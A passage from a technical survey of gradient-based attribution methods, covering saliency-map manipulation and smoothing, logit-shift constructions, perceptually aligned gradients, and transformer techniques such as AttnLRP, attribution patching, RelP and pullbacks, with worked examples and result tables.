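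The shape of the network's function explains why the raw gradient can change a great deal while the output stays the same. Images with the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height on a hill form a contour line, and the gradient points straight uphill from it. The more curved the surface, the more the gradient can turn over a given distance. If the contour is a circle of radius 10, walking 0.05 along it turns the uphill direction by 0.3 degrees. If the radius is 0.1, the same walk turns it by 29 degrees.

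In a ReLU network, the contours consist of flat pieces joined at sharp corners. Softplus, the smooth version of the ReLU, rounds them off. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a softplus network,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ k · C · d

where k controls how sharply softplus bends, C depends on the weights, and d is the distance between the two images along the surface. A smaller k therefore limits how much an attacker can alter the map.

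Their remedy is to switch to softplus only when computing the explanation, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With k around 1, the maps for the manipulated images were close to the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as many passes. Both methods remained considerably harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

However, Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging signed gradients over random noise gives the exact gradient of a different function, the original network averaged over that noise. Averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any such function. If a hospital uses the original network, a stable map from the averaged network may leave out the sensitivity that an attacker could exploit.

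The network's slope changed between the two images, so the manipulation does not show that the derivative was wrong. But a doctor comparing two scans that look the same and get the same diagnosis would reasonably expect the same explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, still cites the result as a reason to worry about the reliability of saliency maps.

### Smoothing the network during training

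Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, built the smoothing into the network itself. After an early layer, they blurred each feature map, mixed the blurred maps with learned weights and added the result to the originals. They then trained the network adversarially. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using raw gradients for the last three rows:

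| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing | Imagenette, ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Concentration on few pixels (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
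| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The faithfulness score measures how far the output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with values estimated from their neighbours. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added noise to the image, and smoothing reduced the change further.

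But adversarial training also increased instability relative to the output, a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Smoothing reversed some of this increase, though the ordinary networks' gradients remained the most stable on this measure. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes logits respond less to small changes, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger score even if the map changes no more than before.

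The biggest drawback was lower accuracy. On Imagenette, the smoothed network got about a third of the images wrong, compared with fewer than 4% for the ordinary one. The faithfulness gains were small by comparison, and on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training alone lowered the faithfulness score from 0.22 to 0.21.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. The networks the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. The study measured how convincing the maps were and did not test whether they helped anyone predict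 what a network would do.

### The same function added to every logit

Blaming the network is harder when two networks give exactly the same probabilities but have different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that anyone can construct such a pair. Take a network with logits zᵢ(x) and add the same function g(x) to all of them. The softmax becomes

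exp(zᵢ + g) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit becomes

∇(zᵢ + g) = ∇zᵢ + ∇g

Since g can be any function with a derivative, ∇g can add almost any pattern to the map.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a "cat" logit of 2x₁ and a "dog" logit of x₂. Let g be 5x₂ − 2x₁. At the input (1, 1):

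| Quantity | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | 2 | 5 |
| "Dog" logit | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of "cat" minus "dog" | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "cat" | (0.54, −0.27) | (0.54, −0.27) |

Raising x₂ makes "cat" less likely in both networks. After the change, however, the "cat" logit depends only on x₂, and its gradient wrongly suggests that x₂ strongly supports "cat".

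*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrates the trick on VGG19, with g set to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to that corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities did not move. Further training on the classification loss would not remove g, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The paper therefore suggests that a similar distortion could arise by accident.

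The last two rows of the table show a partial answer to the objection. A user can take the gradient of the difference between two logits, where g cancels, or of a log-probability, which g does not change. Etmann and colleagues had already noted that the decision depends on differences between scores, not necessarily on individual scores. The objection is therefore strongest against the common practice of explaining a single logit, and it applies to any attribution method that does so, including integrated gradients.

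This does not fully solve the problem with ordinary gradients. When Shah and colleagues repeated DiffROAR with gradients of the loss (minus the log-probability of the correct class), ordinary residual networks still had negative scores for k below about 30%. Srinivas and Fleuret add that loss gradients are close to zero when the network is confident, so a little noise can dominate them.

Their second construction changes the probabilities, but only slightly. It adds ε·sin(mx) to the loss, with ε at 0.001 and m at 10,000. The loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The new slope is arguably correct, since the function really does rise and fall that quickly, but it describes changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. Each wave is about 0.0006 wide, while neighbouring brightness levels in such a file are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

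### Logits as a model of the images

If training leaves g free, it is surprising that ordinary gradient maps show any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier also contains an implicit density model, a description of which images are likely for each class. They treat exp(zᵢ(x)) as proportional to the joint probability of image x and class i. Applying Bayes' rule to these joint probabilities gives back the softmax. If the classes are equally common, it also follows that

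∇zᵢ(x) = ∇log p(x | class i)

On this reading, the gradient of the "cat" logit shows which changes would make the image more typical of a cat. Adding g changes the overall likelihood the model assigns to each image, but not the probability it assigns to each class given that image.

Srinivas and Fleuret expected gradients to look better when this implicit model matched the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which adds a term to the loss that pushes the logit gradients toward those of the true log-density. Another used anti-score-matching, which pushed the implicit model away from the data. A third penalised large gradients. They generated images by following each network's gradients from random starting points, and used a separate classifier to check whether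 each image belonged to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, noisiest with anti-score-matching and clearest with score matching or the gradient penalty. The network trained with anti-score-matching classified images more accurately than the score-matched one, so clear gradients were not simply a sign of a better classifier. But each kind of training could also have changed which evidence the network used, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training should produce a good implicit model. They advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients,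 or at least to use networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

### Clean gradients and faithful ones

In one experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced them with the image's average value, and gave the altered images to the ordinary network. That network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than when they were chosen using its own. The cleaner maps may have done well because they showed where the object was, which is useful for almost any classifier. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network it came from.

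Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason why robust networks have such maps. Realistic images occupy a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to an image produce another realistic image, but most only add noise. They prove that, for very small changes, a network's output is insensitive to the noisy directions exactly to the extent that its gradient points along the manifold. For example, if the gradient's component is 3 along the manifold and 1 perpendicular to it, the perpendicular component accounts for one-tenth of the network's average squared response to random noise. A network that has learned to resist noise must therefore have a gradient that looks more like a realistic change to the image.

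They also argue that the best possible classifier's gradient highlights only the pixels that carry information about the class. This seems to require that the other pixels carry no information about the informative ones. In the earlier example from Kindermans and colleagues, the second input contained only a distractor, but the best model still had to use it to cancel the same distractor in the first input. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the division into informative and uninformative pixels can fail when there are many varied classes, because the background may then help to identify the class.

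They measure how clean a gradient is by its similarity to the gradient of a generative model, a separate model of the images. A high score shows that a gradient resembles a realistic change to the image, but not that it identifies the evidence the classifier used.

The BlockMNIST experiment is better evidence that clean gradients can be faithful. The line pattern in the null block is as easy to see as the digit, so a map that just copied the image would have included both. The adversarially trained networks' gradients left the pattern out, and blacking it out almost never changed their predictions. But the ordinary networks had different gradients even though they made nearly the same predictions on BlockMNIST, so an adversarially trained network's map cannot be used to explain an ordinary network.

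## 2022–2026: Gradients and backward rules in transformers and language models

A small change to the input of a ReLU network usually leaves every gate as it was, so the gradient describes one fixed linear function. This does not hold in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. For each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors at several positions. The weights also depend on the vectors, because the head compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from each position being averaged and applies a softmax to the matching scores. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Most transformers also use a smooth activation function, such as GELU or SiLU, instead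 of ReLU. In each case the network multiplies a signal by a factor that varies with the input, and the gradient includes terms for how that factor would change.

### Moving gates and fixed gates

Take a single unit y = z·g(z), where g is the gate. Its derivative is

g(z) + z·g′(z)

Treating the gate as fixed drops the second term of the derivative and leaves g(z). For a ReLU, g(z) matches the full derivative because the gate is 0 or 1 and its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. For SiLU, where g(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), g(z) and the full derivative can have opposite signs.

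| z | y | Derivative | Derivative × z | Fixed gate | Fixed gate × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.24 |

At z = −2, the derivative is correct for small changes, since raising z slightly lowers y. But multiplying it by z gives 0.18, while the actual contribution is −0.24, because y is −0.24 and would be 0 if z were 0. The fixed gate gives this contribution exactly but gets the slope wrong. With a smooth gate, sensitivity and contribution therefore need different backward passes, and multiplying the sensitivity by the input no longer gives the contribution.

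### Conservative propagation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what this does to gradient × input, which they treated as a form of LRP. They checked whether each part of a transformer conserves relevance. LayerNorm passes on only this fraction of what it receives:

ε ÷ (ε + variance)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through. The reason is simple. Doubling every entry of a vector barely changes the normalised result, so the scores from gradient × input must add up to almost nothing. Individual scores can still be large, but they cancel.

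Attention heads break conservation less predictably. For example, a toy head might have two tokens with values of 1 and −1, which also serve as their matching scores. The softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76.

| Token | Gradient × input | Same, with weights fixed | Drop in output if the token is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| −1 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
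| Total | 1.18 | 0.76 | |

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants on the backward pass, then compute gradient × input as usual. This takes a few extra commands and restores the total, as the third column shows. It also gives the second token the wrong sign. The token's value of −1 pulls the average down, but a value of zero would draw more attention away from the first token and lower the output further.

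More generally, fixing the attention weights removes all credit for directing attention. If a word in a question affects the answer only by steering a head toward the right name, that word gets a score of zero through this head. Guided backpropagation also gave zero to inputs that mattered, but it did so by blocking negative signals, whereas the rules of Ali and colleagues let both positive and negative signals through.

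They tested the rules on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets, molecules and handwritten digits cut into patches. They used an insertion test, which for text started from a sentence of blank tokens. These are four of the nine results, where higher is better:

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
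| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.358 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm divisor fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Holding both the attention weights and LayerNorm fixed ranked first on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removed the lowest-scoring tokens first. Nearly all of the gain came from LayerNorm, and fixing the attention weights alone sometimes made the results slightly worse. The comparison was with gradient × input, so it does not show how well the raw gradient would have done.

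Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers and uses no gradients, comes closest to the old failure. It produces the same map for every class because the attention weights don't depend on which class is chosen. The fixed-weight rules avoid this because their backward signal starts from the chosen class and still passes through positive and negative weights. But the tests scored only one class per input, so they would not have detected a map that was the same for every class.

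Ali and colleagues also used their rules to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge film reviews, by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. Male and female names had similar distributions of scores, but names such as "lee" and "barry" had the most positive scores, and "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those with the most negative. They avoided testing invented sentences because these might be unlike the training data. Swapping the names within real reviews would have kept the inputs fairly close to that data and tested for bias more directly than any attribution.

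### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. It sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing attention. It also splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. For y = ab, each factor gets ab/2, whereas gradient × input gives each the full ab and so counts it twice.

In the toy head, these rules give the tokens 0.55 and 0.05. The second token's score is positive again, in line with the effect of setting that token to zero. The total is 0.59 instead of 0.76, because the softmax does not pass on all the relevance it receives.

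The equal split has a drawback too, because the relevance each factor gets depends on how the network groups the multiplications. If a network computes abc as (ab)c, then c gets half of the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. If it computes a(bc), then a gets half. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does.

AttnLRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, which is the same as multiplying the fixed gate by its input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP code for transformers left out this step. It applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLPs, the layers of ordinary units between them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a full version efficiently, in one backward pass, as the input times a gradient with altered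 local derivatives.

AttnLRP is now used for more than explaining single predictions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules to score tokens in models that handle both images and text, and *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends them to score a model's parameters. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that such rules are incomplete because they don't attribute relevance to token positions, which transformers also use.

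AttnLRP keeps negative relevance, unlike guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, which failed because they discard negative signals. However, LRP also offers a γ-rule for linear layers that favours positive contributions over negative ones. As γ grows, this rule approaches the z⁺-rule, and maps for different classes become more likely to converge.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often want to score an internal component, such as a neuron or attention head, instead of an input. Activation patching does this by experiment. For example, researchers might run a model on "City: Barcelona, Country:" and on "City: Beijing, Country:". They then repeat the first run with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from the second, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes.

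Each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and M is the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference from a baseline, with the second prompt as the baseline. This is an unusually clear test for gradients because the estimate refers to one specific change, which anyone can make to check the estimate.

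Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for the estimate to miss an important component, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose changing a key lowers its matching score from 6 to −2, with one competing key at 0. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02 because the softmax is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025.

The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −0.99, shrinks the estimated total to 0.01.

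For queries and keys, their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, so the component no longer looks negligible.

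On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the gradient-free alternatives that Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* usually improved on it. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the weights. Blocking layers raised the scores of a few neurons whose importance had been badly underestimated, but it helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

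Kramár and colleagues block part of the backward signal, which resembles guided backpropagation, and average absolute values, which loses the sign. But they use the resulting scores only to decide which components to actually patch, so a wrongly high score just wastes some computing time. A wrongly low score is more serious because nobody checks that component. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

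### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's backward signal. It held LayerNorm's divisor and the activation gates fixed during the backward pass, and in models whose MLPs multiply two values together, it halved the backward signal at the product. It did not hold the attention weights fixed, so the gradient still passed through the softmax.

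A two-entry vector shows why fixing the divisor can help. Suppose a layer divides the vector by its length and the output is the first entry of the result. Swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero in both directions, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Holding the length at 1 gives the correct estimate, −1. But fixing the length gives a worse estimate when the swap changes only the vector's length. Going from (1, 0) to (2, 0) has no effect on the output, and the ordinary gradient correctly gives an estimate of 0, while the fixed-length estimate is 1.

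Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", which the model has to complete with the right name. The table gives correlations with the true effects for five of their eight models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | RelP |
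|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the same number of passes. The gradient was already good for attention outputs in most models. The difference was most dramatic for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the result people tend to quote, where the gradient's correlation was 0.006 and RelP's was 0.956. RelP was weakest on the largest model, Qwen2-7B. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so RelP could overstate every effect threefold and still score 1.

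This is nonetheless the best evidence so far that a modified backward rule can beat the gradient on a well-defined test. RelP's scores were checked against measured effects on the difference between two named answers, whereas supporters of guided backpropagation had only clean pictures. The evidence covers only one task, with three sentence templates, and one choice of rules, which does not include the γ-rule.

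*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has since used RelP to find circuits, the groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work relies on a similar simplification. It freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt, and replaces the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. The direct effect of one active unit on another is then linear, so its attribution is exact for the frozen model. However, as with the rule of Ali and colleagues, the resulting graph does not show why a head attended where it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's work among recent discoveries of circuits in large language models.

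### Measuring the gradient's error

Two papers from 2026 keep the ordinary gradient and try to correct its error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this error as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The error was between 7% and 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task.

They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, and much less to the curve of the patched unit's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on the unit's own curve left errors above 750%. Their correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion,

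½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output. This accounts for how the gradient itself changes along the way. It takes one extra backward pass, or several if the software divides a large patch into smaller steps.

| Model and task | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
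| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |

The correction worked very well on some tasks, but for Pythia a single step overshot and doubled the error. It helped less on factual recall, where five steps cut the error by just over a fifth for two of the five models and by less than a tenth for the other three. For those tasks, Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random one, which may move the activations too far for a local expansion to be accurate.

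The last column shows that a modified backward rule can do worse than the plain gradient, as GIM did on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM alters how the gradient passes through the softmax and normalisation. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM's designers had a different target, the connections between components. They did not test RelP, so their result does not show that every modified rule does worse.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that many of the gradient's errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimate for every component they have not patched. If the sampled errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, each of those estimates rises by 0.3. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

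On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts of the same kind. Learning a correction for each component from earlier prompts cut the error in the component's estimated average effect on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but this is worthwhile only in analyses of thousands of prompts. Both papers score components one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from those components is faithful.

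### Pullbacks

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025, revised 2026), Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń extend the fixed gate into a general replacement for the gradient. Ignoring biases, they write a network's output as W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) combines the weights, gates, attention weights and normalisation factors that apply to the input x. Their "pullback" is the row of W(x) for the chosen class. Unlike the gradient, it omits the terms for how W(x) changes with x.

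In a network of ReLUs and max-pooling, this is simply the gradient. To get anything different, they have to soften the gates on the backward pass. They replace the ReLU's 0 or 1 with

Φ(z ÷ τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. A ReLU with an input of 0.3 then passes 69% of the returning signal, and one with an input of −0.3 passes 31%. They likewise share the signal among the positions of a pooling window instead of sending it all to the largest. The predictions do not change.

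A softened gate is roughly the chance that the ReLU would be on for a slightly different input, so the method resembles SmoothGrad in a single pass. Like SmoothGrad, it describes how the network behaves around the input rather than exactly at it. It also sends signals through units that were off, as DeconvNet did, but only through those near their threshold, and it treats positive and negative signals alike.

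Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four methods: the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, a variant that also adds noise to the weights, and gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the image to raise a class's score. They compared the two versions of each method on five measures, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were unclear. Five of the seven losses were on Monotonicity Correlation, which measures whether replacing higher-scoring pixels with random values disturbs the output more. There was one loss each on Faithfulness Correlation, a similar test that uses patches, and Max Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

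The single-pass results separate the two ingredients, because PVT's gates were already smooth and Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften them further.

| Measure | ResNet50, gradient | ResNet50, softened pullback | PVT, gradient | PVT, pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Attribution on the right image in a mosaic (higher) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
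| Faithfulness Correlation (higher) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Monotonicity Correlation (higher) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Max Sensitivity (lower) | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Softening the gates greatly improved results on ResNet50. Holding them fixed on PVT helped much less and slightly worsened two of the measures. The paper's title and theory concern the fixed gate, but most of its improvement seems to come from the softening.

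Satkiewicz and colleagues also correlated each map for the correct class with a map for a random class. On ResNet50, the average correlation was close to zero for both the gradient and the softened pullback, but positive and negative values cancel in an average. The spread suggests a typical size of about 0.4 for the pullback and 0.2 for the gradient, so pullback maps for two classes are more alike, or closer to exact negatives of each other, than gradient maps are. Noise may explain some of the gradient's lower correlation. Pullback maps still differ between classes far more than those of guided backpropagation, which are nearly identical. None of the measures involved randomising the weights, so it is still unknown whether pullbacks pass that test.

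The ascent version did worse than gradient ascent on the class comparison, with an average correlation on ResNet50 of 0.21, against 0.002 for gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that classes share visual features, and their pictures partly support this. Ten steps toward "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich, which a class-insensitive method could not do. But a beak that was never in the photograph cannot have contributed to the network's original output. The ascent pictures show which features would serve as evidence for a class, so a user still needs a separate test to find out what the network relied on in a given photograph.
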